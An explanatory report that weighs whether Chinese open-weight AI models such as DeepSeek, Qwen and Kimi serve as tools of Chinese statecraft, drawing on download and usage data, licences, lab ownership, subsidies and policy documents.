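# Chinese open-weight AI models as an instrument of Beijing's statecraft

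## What does it mean to call a downloadable AI model an instrument of the Chinese state?

Chinese open-weight AI models are AI systems that companies in China publish as files anyone can download, run and modify. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. The best-known Chinese families are DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM.

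Chinese official media present the country's open-weight models as a public good. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, describes advanced and affordable tools that will help poorer countries and small developers across an "intelligence gap". Another account, common among American analysts, is that Beijing plans to use the free models to get other countries to build on Chinese technology, depend on it and so become easier to influence. The two accounts can overlap, since a useful gift may also create dependence. Judging them requires some knowledge of what a user receives in a download and what the maker gives up.

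### What the download contains

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a relatively short program that does arithmetic with them. Training adjusts the weights, over trillions of words of text, until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model without its developer's involvement.

Suppose a developer in Nairobi wants a chatbot that answers farmers' questions in Swahili. Alibaba's Qwen3 family supports 119 languages and comes in eight sizes, from 0.6 billion parameters to 235 billion. She picks a version with 8 billion, downloads about 16 gigabytes from Hugging Face, the American website where labs publish most such models, and runs it on her own machine, so the farmers' questions never reach Alibaba. She then trains the model further on a few thousand examples of good farming advice, which changes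 its parameters slightly, and publishes the result under a new name as a derivative of Qwen. Other people can download her model and train it again without dealing with Alibaba.

Real derivatives work the same way. DeepSeek made smaller versions of its R1 model by training Qwen and Meta's Llama models to imitate it, a technique called distillation. Singapore's national AI programme built Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, a model for Southeast Asian languages, on top of Qwen.

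The developer's right to do all this comes from a licence. Qwen3 carries Apache 2.0, a standard American software licence that allows use, modification and redistribution, and whose copyright permission is irrevocable. DeepSeek chose the shorter MIT licence for R1. Terms vary, and they have loosened. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of the Chinese labs, notes that Alibaba had limited some of its 2024 models to research. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 still requires a visible credit in any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

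If the developer had chosen a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, she would have received no file. Her software would send each question to the company's servers through a paid connection called an API, and the company could read her questions, raise the price, change the model or close her account. A lab that publishes weights gives up those powers over everyone who downloads them. There is no "kill switch", as Hedlin puts it, and the lab cannot recall the file.

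The same labs also sell API access, though, and a customer of DeepSeek's API is in roughly the same position as a customer of Anthropic's. Sometimes the API is the only way to use a model. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, could try it only through the company's servers, though Moonshot promised to release the weights by 4 November. It kept the promise, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), but the model was in practice closed for twelve days.

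A model's size also affects who can run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte per parameter the file is about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a laptop can run. The developer in Nairobi could download it but not run it, so she would probably rent access from a cloud company. Her independence would then depend more on who owns the cloud than on the licence. Meinhardt and colleagues argue similarly that countries that want AI under their own control still depend on a foreign firm if they run an open model on its cloud.

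Chinese officials and companies usually call these models "open source", which causes confusion. A programmer can read the code of ordinary open-source software, see what it does and rebuild it. With only the weights, the developer can test her Qwen model as much as she likes, but she cannot tell from its 8 billion numbers why it gives a certain answer, and she cannot rebuild it without the training data, which labs rarely share. People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's newspaper, acknowledges in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) that "open source" in AI primarily means "open weights".

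### The labs and their owners

Five labs matter most here, and none of them is a government body. Meinhardt and colleagues described the ownership of four of them as of December 2025.

- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, is a private startup that grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which pays for it.
- Qwen comes from the cloud-computing arm of Alibaba, the publicly traded e-commerce group.
- Moonshot AI, the Beijing startup behind Kimi, is private, with Alibaba and Tencent among its investors.
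- Z.ai, also called Zhipu, makes the GLM models. It began at Tsinghua University and has taken money from Alibaba, Tencent and state entities.
- MiniMax, a startup that makes the M series, has since sold shares to the public, as has Z.ai, according to 钛媒体's *MiniMax不是慕容复*, a commentary on a Chinese business site.

The Stanford study lists state investors for only one of its four labs, Z.ai. This is limited evidence of the other labs' independence, because a government can pressure a company in which it has no stake. More than a dozen Chinese organisations, including Tencent, Baidu and a state-backed academy in Beijing, publish powerful models and compete for the same users.

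### From R1 to the models of December 2026

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The model's ability and low cost so surprised investors that the American chipmaker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history. Developers liked R1 because it was free, adaptable, cheap to run and good enough for many jobs, even where other models did better. Alibaba followed with Qwen3 in April, and in July Moonshot released Kimi K2 and Z.ai released GLM-4.5. Baidu also published weights in June 2025, although its chief executive had been among the most outspoken Chinese advocates of closed models.

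During 2026 the lead among open models changed hands every few months. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. In September Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars, took first place with MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Franzen, *'Better than DeepSeek'*, 2026). Moonshot retook it in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro. MiniMax launched M4 on 3 December and planned to publish the weights some weeks later, according to 爱范儿's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026).

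M4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro share the top score among these models, 47 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). But *MiniMax M4 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reported that on 4 December M4's public repository held only a technical report and a notice that weights were coming. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* page accordingly lists the model as proprietary. Kimi K3.1 Pro was therefore the highest-scoring Chinese model that anyone could download in early December.

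The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scores 65 on the same index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page. The size of that 18-point gap depends heavily on the nine tests the index combines. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, it scored 55 on the version of the index then in use, three points behind the leader. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version with harder tests, more of them private, and Kimi scored 46, twelve points behind the same leader, although neither model had changed. The rest of the gap opened in November, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

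Chinese labs may have tuned their models to the older, more public tests, or the new version may give more weight to tasks the models do badly. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% on a set of scientific research tasks where the best closed model scored 63%, yet it beat every other model on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. The published scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and both may be.

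The gap looks smaller on other measures. Hedlin cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills. Chinese models are also much cheaper. A task from the index costs an average of $26.54 with Fable 5.2, $3.68 with Kimi K3.1 Pro and $1.74 with M4. No Chinese model will suit a foreign bank or laboratory that needs the best available, but users who need only a decent model can get one for a seventh of the price or less.

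### Intention, control and effect

Statecraft is a government's use of the means available to it to influence other governments and societies. The standard work on its economic side is the political scientist David Baldwin's *Economic Statecraft* (1985). For any attempt at influence, Baldwin asks what means the government uses, whom it is trying to influence, and which part of their behaviour, including beliefs and attitudes, it wants to change. He defines economic means as resources with a market price, a category that includes tariffs, embargoes, loans and foreign aid. Since foreign aid counts, a model can still count if it is free.

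Before the word "instrument" fits an open-weight model, three questions need answers.

One test is whether the Chinese state intends the model to serve its ends. The day after the launch of Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping urged the audience at a large AI conference in Shanghai to promote open source and spoke of a "rare, historic opportunity", The Wire China reported. His remarks show that he favours openness, but not that he wants foreigners to depend on Kimi or that Moonshot published the weights on anyone's instructions. Moonshot had its own commercial reasons to publish them. Chinese and Western labs give models away in the hope that many users will later pay for other services. Better evidence of intent would be a policy document that sets foreign adoption as a goal, money tied to that goal, or diplomats who offer models and ask for something in return.

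**Can the state direct the tool?** Beijing may be able to direct Alibaba's hosted service and its next Qwen model, but not copies of Qwen that people have already downloaded. A government can raise a tariff, lower it or aim it at a single country. Beijing has no comparable control over a file on a developer's machine in Nairobi, because even Alibaba cannot switch it off. But Alibaba is subject to Chinese law, so Beijing can influence what goes into the next Qwen model, decide whether foreigners may download it, and reach the servers behind Alibaba's API. Private ownership does not prevent this. Washington, for example, relies mostly on private banks to carry out its financial sanctions.

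In 2023 many Chinese labs built their first models on Llama, which came from the American company Meta. This gave Washington no obvious leverage over them, and they soon had models of their own. But they also had engineers and chips that most countries lack, so their example understates the leverage Beijing could have over today's users of Chinese models.

The planned-dependence account requires Beijing to keep some hold on the people who use the models. Such a hold would weaken the public-good account, because a gift is more convincing when the giver cannot take it back.

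**Does the tool change what others do?** Under Baldwin's definition it doesn't have to, just as a sanction that changes nothing is still a sanction. But both accounts assert that the models have large effects abroad, and an instrument with no effect would hardly be worth arguing about. Those effects should be measured against what people would have done otherwise. If the developer in Nairobi would have found a French or American model that served her farmers equally well, Qwen changed only which model she used. Its effect was much larger if she could afford no other model that handled Swahili.

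Even then, only her software has changed. Influence in Baldwin's sense has to affect something Beijing wants from other people, such as a government's vote at the United Nations, its choice of telecoms supplier, or what its citizens believe about Taiwan. A Singaporean government programme did choose Qwen, and that may bring Alibaba cloud customers across the region, but download counts don't show whether the choice changed Singapore's policy on anything else. China can also gain without anyone in Beijing attempting to influence others, for example if an American lab doubles its prices and its customers switch to Kimi.

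## How widely are Chinese open-weight models used outside China?

Software developers in many countries build on Chinese open-weight models, and by several measures now choose them more often than American open models. People who want to chat with an AI mostly use American services, though DeepSeek's chatbot has a large share of users in Belarus, Cuba and Russia. Nobody has counted everyone who uses Chinese models abroad. The available figures cover downloads, derivatives, traffic through one company and website visits, and several well-known claims about the models come from treating one of these as a measure of overall use.

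### Downloads from Hugging Face

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 prominent language models on Hugging Face and publishes the list. In March 2025 the American models on the list had 177 million downloads and the Chinese ones 97 million. The Chinese total passed the American one in late July 2025, though other writers often give the date as August. By March 2026 the Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, the American ones 723 million and the European ones 163 million. Lambert's ATOM Project campaigns for more American open models, so it has a reason to stress the gap, but the report's data and method are unusually easy to check.

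Lambert and Brand assign each model to the country where its maker is headquartered. A download of Qwen in Shanghai therefore adds as much to the Chinese total as one in Nairobi, and the total can't show how much of the use is outside China. The other download counts have the same problem.

Alibaba's Qwen had 942 million downloads by March 2026, about four fifths of the Chinese total. In February it had 153.6 million, more than twice as many as the next eight organisations combined. About three quarters of all the downloads in the study went to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. By late May 2026, Qwen3-0.6B, which is small enough for a phone, had 108 million downloads, while the much more famous Kimi K2.5 had 11.7 million. *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, compares the adoption of newer labs such as Moonshot, Z.ai and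 MiniMax to "a rounding error".

American models do better in the mid-sized class, from 100 to 250 billion parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads by May, compared with 4.4 million for the most popular Qwen model in that class. DeepSeek leads among the largest models, with 47% of downloads.

Broader counts give higher totals and also put Chinese models ahead of American ones. In The Decoder's table for 2025, Chinese models have 2.7 billion downloads, or 44.2% of the total, and American models have 27.9%. Hugging Face (2026) also puts China ahead in monthly and overall downloads, although about half of all downloads on the site go to models from individuals or groups with no clear home country. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months. That would be about 500 million a month, over three times the rate Lambert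 and Brand found in February. Qwen downloads may have grown that fast, or Fortune's figure may cover more models or websites.

The largest figure in circulation is 10 billion worldwide downloads of Chinese open models. Wang Weiming, chief engineer of China's industry ministry, announced it at a press conference on 20 July, according to People's Daily Online's *中国、AIオープンソースLLMの世界累計ダウンロード数が100億回を突破* (2026). People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) repeated it on 21 November and credited the ministry, but did not explain which models or websites the ministry had counted. Without a method, the figure is weak evidence of foreign use. It may include ModelScope, Alibaba's own download site, in which case a good part of it is probably Chinese developers downloading Chinese models.

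### Why a download is not a user

Hugging Face records a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files from its servers. Many of these requests come from programs. For example, software companies run automatic tests every time an engineer changes the code, and a test that needs a language model may download a new copy each time. A cloud company, by contrast, can download a model once and serve it to customers for a year.

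The following example, with invented numbers, covers one month and four kinds of use.

| Who uses the model | Downloads | People served |
|---|---:|---:|
| The developer in Nairobi, who runs Qwen for farmers | 1 | 20,000 |
| A Berlin software firm whose tests fetch a small Qwen model 50 times a day | 1,500 | 0 |
| A cloud company in Virginia that hosts Kimi | 1 | 300,000 |
| People who use DeepSeek's own app | 0 | 100,000 |
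| **Total** | **1,502** | **420,000** |

The Berlin firm accounts for 99.9% of the downloads but has no users. If it switched its tests to Google's Gemma, downloads of Chinese models would fall from 1,502 to 2, but all 420,000 people would still be using Chinese models.

Real downloads are probably less lopsided, but the bias toward small models is large. Lambert and Brand estimate that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion, partly because automated tests load it more often. Alibaba's Qwen family includes many tiny models, while Moonshot's Kimi models are huge, so Qwen's lead in downloads doesn't show that it has more users.

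Lambert and Brand defend downloads as a measure on the ground that their data on derivatives and hosted use show the same trends. This is a fair defence of using downloads to compare countries over time, since American models attract automated traffic too. But the 1.15 billion downloads can't be converted into a number of users, because there is no typical number of downloads per user.

### Derivatives

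Derivatives are better evidence than downloads that someone chose a model deliberately, because they take more effort to make. Hugging Face had more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models at the end of 2025, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. By August 2026 Alibaba was claiming more than 300,000, Fortune reported.

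These totals depend on what counts as a derivative. Luong's tallies for individual models include merged models and compressed copies, which anyone can make in minutes without changing the model's knowledge. Lambert and Brand exclude most compressed copies and any derivative with five or fewer downloads. Qwen still looks dominant after this filtering. Its share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, when Meta's Llama had 11%.

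Some of the people adapting Qwen are in China, however. The most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025 was a video-captioning model that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had made from Qwen. DeepSeek's small Qwen-based versions of R1 are also derivatives. A count of derivatives also gives a hobbyist's experiment the same weight as Singapore's national model, and most derivatives probably have few users. *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (news.baeke.info, 2026), which summarises a review by Hugging Face, reports that 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face have been downloaded fewer than 200 times.

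### The claim about 30% of the world's AI work

Almost none of the use of models through hosting companies shows up on Hugging Face, but those companies can count the tokens (words and parts of words) that a model reads and writes. The best-known public figures come from OpenRouter, which gives developers a single connection to many open and closed models and passes each request to a firm that runs the chosen model.

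OpenRouter's *State of AI*, a study of 100 trillion tokens carried out with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that Chinese open models averaged about 13% of the platform's weekly tokens over the year. Their share rose from a low of 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Several outlets then applied this peak on one platform to the whole world, which led to the common claim that Chinese models handle 30% of "global AI workloads". One example is ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*.

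Since then, the Chinese share of OpenRouter has grown well beyond 30%. In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, six Chinese models in the top nine processed 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). That makes the Chinese share at least 53%. The three American models in the top nine processed about 19 trillion, or 9%. Lower-ranked models processed the remaining 38%, which the press reports don't break down by country, so the American share may be several times higher than 9%.

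State media again describe OpenRouter usage as world usage. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), a Global Times article, gives OpenRouter's total for a week in October, 172 trillion tokens, as the amount that AI models processed "worldwide". This cannot be right, because the November People's Daily article that has the 10 billion downloads also puts token use in China alone at more than 500 trillion a day. OpenRouter's 210 trillion a week is 30 trillion a day, about 6% of the Chinese figure.

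OpenRouter's customers are also an unusual group. A bank with a Microsoft or Google contract sends its requests directly to that company, so they don't appear in OpenRouter's data, while a developer who wants to compare prices has good reason to use OpenRouter. Some of those developers may be in China, since Chinese was the second most common prompt language in the 2025 study, after English. The weekly rankings count requests to a Chinese model the same way whether they run on a server in Hangzhou or in Virginia.

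Counting tokens favors cheap models. Two versions of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed over 80 trillion tokens in that November week, more than a third of the platform's total. The ranking by spending is different. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026), a report on a Chinese state news site, gives spending figures for writing software, the kind of task on which OpenRouter's customers spend most. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 22% of that spending, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro with 10.1%. Developers therefore seem to send bulk work to Chinese models but still pay for American ones when a job is harder or mistakes are more serious.

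OpenRouter users also switch models quickly. Lambert and Brand compared the ten most used open models on the platform and found that Meta's share of tokens fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, had 27.2% by January 2026. Chinese models together had 72.7% of the tokens in this comparison, but that figure is not comparable with the 30% because it excludes Claude, GPT and all other closed models. The Chinese labs have had real success in this market, but their customers could leave just as quickly.

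### The claim about 80% of American startups

Luong's paper also repeats the claim, often heard in Washington, that 80% of US startups use Chinese base models. Luong calls the figure a rough estimate by a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. The partner was Martin Casado, and another account of his remark applies the figure only to startups that use open-source models.

If a quarter of American startups built on open models and 80% of those used Chinese ones, Chinese models would be in use at 20% of all American startups, not 80%. Even the narrower claim, that 80% of startups using open models choose Chinese ones, is one investor's impression of the companies that investors like Casado meet, not a survey result.

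The impression is believable, though, given the figures for derivatives and some well-known cases. Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service chatbots because it is cheap and good enough, Luong writes. The coding tool Cursor built its Composer model on a large Chinese model, according to Interconnects. Both companies could afford American models, so their choice is better evidence of the Chinese models' quality than a student's choice of a free model would be.

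### Chatbot use by country

Evidence on individual countries is mostly about chatbots, which people use through a website or an app. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), a study for the American research institute RAND, estimates monthly visits from 135 countries to seven American and thirteen Chinese chatbot sites. The Chinese share of visits rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. By August 2025 it had fallen to about 7%, even though the Chinese sites other than DeepSeek had continued to grow.

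The Chinese share of visits varied widely by country. Chinese sites took more than 10% of visits in 30 countries and more than 20% in 11, with the biggest gains in developing countries and in countries with close political and economic ties to China. Wang and Siler-Evans doubt that diplomacy has much influence on which chatbot ordinary people use, although this pattern is consistent with it and they found that China engages more countries on AI than the United States does, earlier and more often. They also doubt that price explains much, since nearly every chatbot has a free version.

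Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) has more recent estimates, for the second half of 2025. DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. Its use was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions, and remained low in North America and Europe. Microsoft bases these estimates on anonymised data from its own products and adjusts them for differences in devices and internet access. The estimates must depend heavily on those adjustments in countries where most people go online with a cheap Android phone. Microsoft also sells a competing chatbot, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate DeepSeek's success.

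DeepSeek's popularity in Belarus, Cuba and Russia owes much to American companies and the American government. US services face restrictions there or people have little access to foreign technology, so DeepSeek often had no serious American competitor. Africa is a better test of DeepSeek's appeal because American chatbots are available in much of the continent. Microsoft says DeepSeek is popular there because it is free and needs no credit card, and because Chinese firms, including the telecoms company Huawei, have promoted it through partnerships and built it into telecoms services. The Associated Press story *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*, carried by AM 590 The Answer, adds that DeepSeek is popular in many places where it is the default chatbot on Chinese-made phones.

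A ratio of "two to four times" can still describe a small number of people. In the first quarter of 2026, 15.4% of working-age people in the Global South used AI, compared with 27.5% in richer countries, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). If DeepSeek had 15% of the AI users in a country with the Global South's average rate, about one in 43 working-age people there would be using it.

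Neither RAND's data nor Microsoft's can show how many people in these countries use the weights. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) points out that web traffic misses any organisation that downloads a model and runs it itself. Wang and Siler-Evans would not count the Nairobi developer's 20,000 farmers, and Hugging Face would record only her single download. Someone in Minsk who opens DeepSeek's app, meanwhile, is counted as a user of a Chinese model without having downloaded any weights.

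Microsoft treats DeepSeek's spread as a success for open-source AI and credits both the MIT licence and the free chatbot. The licence matters to African firms that host the model themselves, but people who use the free app do not need it. DeepSeek could have offered the same app on the same Huawei handsets without publishing any weights, so most of what is known about African use could also be true of a closed Chinese model.

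## Who chose openness, the Chinese government or the labs?

Openness was mostly the labs' choice. They published their weights for commercial reasons, and the government made open models a central part of its AI policy only after DeepSeek had shown how well they could do abroad. Beijing had helped before then by promoting open-source software since 2017, and it pays part of the cost of developing AI in China. But most of that money is available to open and closed labs alike, and some of China's largest AI companies have kept their best models closed.

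### Open source in Chinese policy, 2017 to 2026

The State Council, China's cabinet, brought open source into AI policy in July 2017. Its New Generation AI Development Plan promoted open collaboration as a way to combine the strengths of universities, companies and the state, Meinhardt and colleagues write. Google and Facebook had already published free programming tools for AI, and Chinese firms launched similar projects, such as Baidu's Apollo platform for self-driving cars, according to Luong. The 14th Five-Year Plan, from 2021, encouraged companies to open their software code and hardware designs. Both plans predate ChatGPT and came too early to deal with the weights of large language models.

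According to Luong's count, based on data from the research group Epoch AI, Chinese labs' open models first outnumbered their closed ones in 2023, and grew from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025. Officials both liked openness and worried about it. A July 2023 regulation on generative AI commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) traces this pairing to a 2014 declaration by Xi. In October 2023 the foreign ministry endorsed open-source AI to a foreign audience in its Global AI Governance Initiative.

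The most detailed text on openness is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (August 2025), or "AI+" plan. In the section on open source, the State Council promises to support sites where developers share models, tools and data, and encourages universities to count open-source work towards students' credits and professors' assessments. In the section on global cooperation, it calls AI an international public good, and wants AI technology to be "open-source and accessible" and the Global South to get help using it.

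Foreign use is therefore a stated aim, but the plan's numerical targets are domestic. For example, it aims for adoption of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It sets no target for foreign users or downloads and does not require any company to publish weights.

American critics often cite one phrase from the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025). The US House Committee on Homeland Security, in a joint report with the House's China committee, writes that the State Council "explicitly directed" the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The committees combine two separate clauses. In the Chinese original, the ecosystem should be open to the world (面向全球开放), while "international influence" (国际影响力) describes the open-source projects and development tools that China should develop.

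Chinese officials use this kind of phrase for many things they would like foreigners to notice. The 2026 five-year plan also calls for science awards and talent centres "with global influence". The State Council was asking for prominent projects, not for leverage over the people who use them. The committees' wording is closer to that of a 2025 notice from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, *上海市经济信息化委关于征集本市2025年度人工智能开源社区与开源产品的通知*. The notice invites local open-source projects to put themselves forward, and its stated aim is an open-source ecosystem with global influence.

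The *15th Five Year Plan*, for 2026 to 2030, has surprisingly little on open-source AI, given how well Chinese open models had done the year before. One sentence promises to strengthen the open-source ecosystem, and a box on global cooperation adds "globally open-source technology systems", next to a plan to set up WAICO, the intergovernmental AI body now based in Shanghai. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, calls the government's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". Officials were more ambitious in a separate plan for manufacturing, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, which aims for a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem (translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre).

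*China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) interprets the five-year plan to mean that Beijing is taking control of where companies build data centres partly to make training cheaper, so that labs can afford to give their models away. The plan does include central coordination of data centres and cheaper computing for small and medium-sized companies. But its chapter on computing does not link either to publishing weights, and cheaper training would help a closed lab just as much.

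### Who gets the money

Most public support for AI in China lowers the price of something every lab or its customers need. Provincial governments give out vouchers covering 20% to 50% of the cost of renting cloud computers for training, according to *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026). Luong writes that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to 50%, although data centres there were running at only 20% to 30% of capacity. The government also subsidises customers' spending on APIs and on licences for trained models.

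None of these subsidies depends on whether a lab publishes its weights. If a lab rents $10 million of computing and a voucher covers 30% of it, the lab saves $3 million whether it uploads the model to Hugging Face or keeps it on its own servers. Help with API bills may slightly favour closed models, since someone who runs downloaded weights has no API bill. The subsidies make it easier for a lab to survive whether it gives its model away or sells it cheaply.

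Some local governments do pay specifically for openness. Luong writes that Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have put millions into open-source AI. The Shanghai municipal government's *上海市加强开源体系建设实施方案* (2025) sets targets for 2027 of one or two open-source communities with international influence, 100 companies that make money from open source, more than 200 good projects and over 3 million developers. The city also promises vouchers for computing and for models, and support for open-source platforms that launch overseas sites, add languages and hold events abroad.

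Shanghai's plan comes closest of all these texts to tying money to foreign adoption, but it is only one city's plan, and its overseas support is for the platforms that host models. The city also set a low standard for success in its 2025 notice, which required a model or dataset to have 10,000 downloads across all sites. The Berlin firm whose tests download Qwen 1,500 times a month would reach that total by itself in seven months.

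State money is harder to trace to particular labs. Z.ai is the clearest case of state support. It raised $257 million in a series of state-backed funding rounds in early 2025, according to a Reuters report that Meinhardt and colleagues cite. By contrast, they conclude that DeepSeek succeeded with little or no direct help from the state. According to CyberScoop, an earlier House report placed DeepSeek in a state-sponsored innovation corridor in Hangzhou and tied it to Zhejiang Lab, a state-linked organisation. These connections are evidence of contact with local officials, but they don't show how much state money, if any, DeepSeek received.

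The other labs have large private sources of funding. MiniMax raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Alibaba, which has also invested in Moonshot, can fund Qwen from its other businesses. Any of these companies may also have used vouchers or cheap electricity, but Kotasthane and colleagues name no lab that did. The House committees write that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with the help of state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. This is a fair description of Z.ai, but there is no good public evidence that it describes DeepSeek, the lab that did most to make open weights popular.

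Z.ai kept its flagship model closed while DeepSeek was publishing its models. If state money had led labs to publish, Z.ai should have done so first. Z.ai published GLM-4.5 a few months after its state-backed funding in 2025, so the money could have played a part, but one of its executives gives a different explanation for the release.

### What the labs say about it

Li Zixuan, Z.ai's product director, explains the company's move to open weights in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024. After DeepSeek released R1, Z.ai's leaders saw that a lab could become famous by giving its model away and still earn something from its API and partnerships. "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it," Li said.

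Li also said that when a Chinese company sells in America, "people just don't accept your API". An American bank that would never send customer records to a server in Beijing can run GLM on its own machines or rent it from an American cloud company. Z.ai may earn nothing from that bank, but it would have earned nothing otherwise, and the bank's engineers get to know Z.ai's models. Z.ai had particular reason to worry about American trust, because four days before R1 came out, Washington had put it on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies can export to it.

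DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made a less commercial case for openness in a 2024 interview that Kotasthane and colleagues quote. Liang said that the "moats created by closed source are temporary", because rivals catch up anyway, and called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". Liang also believed that contributing to open source earns a company respect. DeepSeek's backing from a hedge fund allows it to put less weight on commercial returns.

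In March 2024, when Kimi was still closed, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said that publishing the weights of a leading model would very likely be irrational, and that laggards might do it "to stir things up". By August 2025 Moonshot had published Kimi K2, and Yang described the decision as a mixture of belief and market tactics. Yang said openness did not improve the base model but helped find customers, such as a startup that wants to build a legal assistant on top of K2. The 2024 statement is probably the better guide to Moonshot's thinking, because Yang had no open model to defend at the time.

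Alibaba has a more ordinary reason for openness, which is that it sells cloud computing. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open models increase demand for AI and so for computing, and that companies with their own clouds can profit from this while companies that only develop models struggle to. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter. Kotasthane and colleagues attribute much of this growth to developers who build on Qwen, but it may also have other causes, and anyone who runs Qwen on their own machine or on Amazon's cloud pays Alibaba nothing.

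Executives have reasons to present their decisions as principled or clever, so the models they keep closed may be more informative than their interviews. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, although it has published smaller models, including one for video captioning. Alibaba publishes most of the Qwen family but sold Qwen3-Max only through its API. Cheung and Wang write that in January 2026 Chinese media reported a dispute inside Alibaba between the technical team, which favoured publishing weights in full, and managers, who were more concerned about API revenue. The dispute may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud business.

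Beijing does not appear to have ordered its labs to publish their models, since ByteDance has kept models closed and Alibaba's managers have argued over whether to publish theirs.

### How a shortage of chips favours open weights

According to Cheung and Wang, Liang told investors in May 2026 that China has only 5% of America's compute, and that this puts it two years behind. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) found a similar gap between individual sites. It estimated in November that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and even its best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work.

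These estimates measure different things, so one does not confirm the other, and Liang was speaking to people who might invest more if the shortfall seemed large. But spending also suggests a large shortfall. Luong cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that four American companies spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure and equipment in 2025, while China's main cloud companies spent less than $40 billion. Bank of America's estimate for China was $98 billion, still far below the American total.

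A lab needs chips to train a model and then to serve it to users. Training takes a large number of chips for weeks or months. Serving takes chips for as long as people use the model, and more of them as usage grows.

Suppose a lab has 10,000 chips, each able to serve 500 users. If it keeps its model closed and attracts 4 million users, it needs 8,000 chips to serve them and has 2,000 left to train the next model. If it publishes the weights and other companies' clouds serve 3 million of those users, it needs only 2,000 chips for the remaining million. It gives up the fees from those 3 million users but has 8,000 chips for training, four times as many as before.

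Openness also saves compute because labs don't have to repeat experiments that their rivals have published. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, compares this to a study group and says that Chinese companies "cannot win on a closed-source basis, so they share". Chipmakers benefit too. With the weights, Huawei's engineers can tune their chips and software directly to a popular model. Liang says that Chinese products are already reducing the advantage Nvidia gets from its programming software, CUDA, although it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's.

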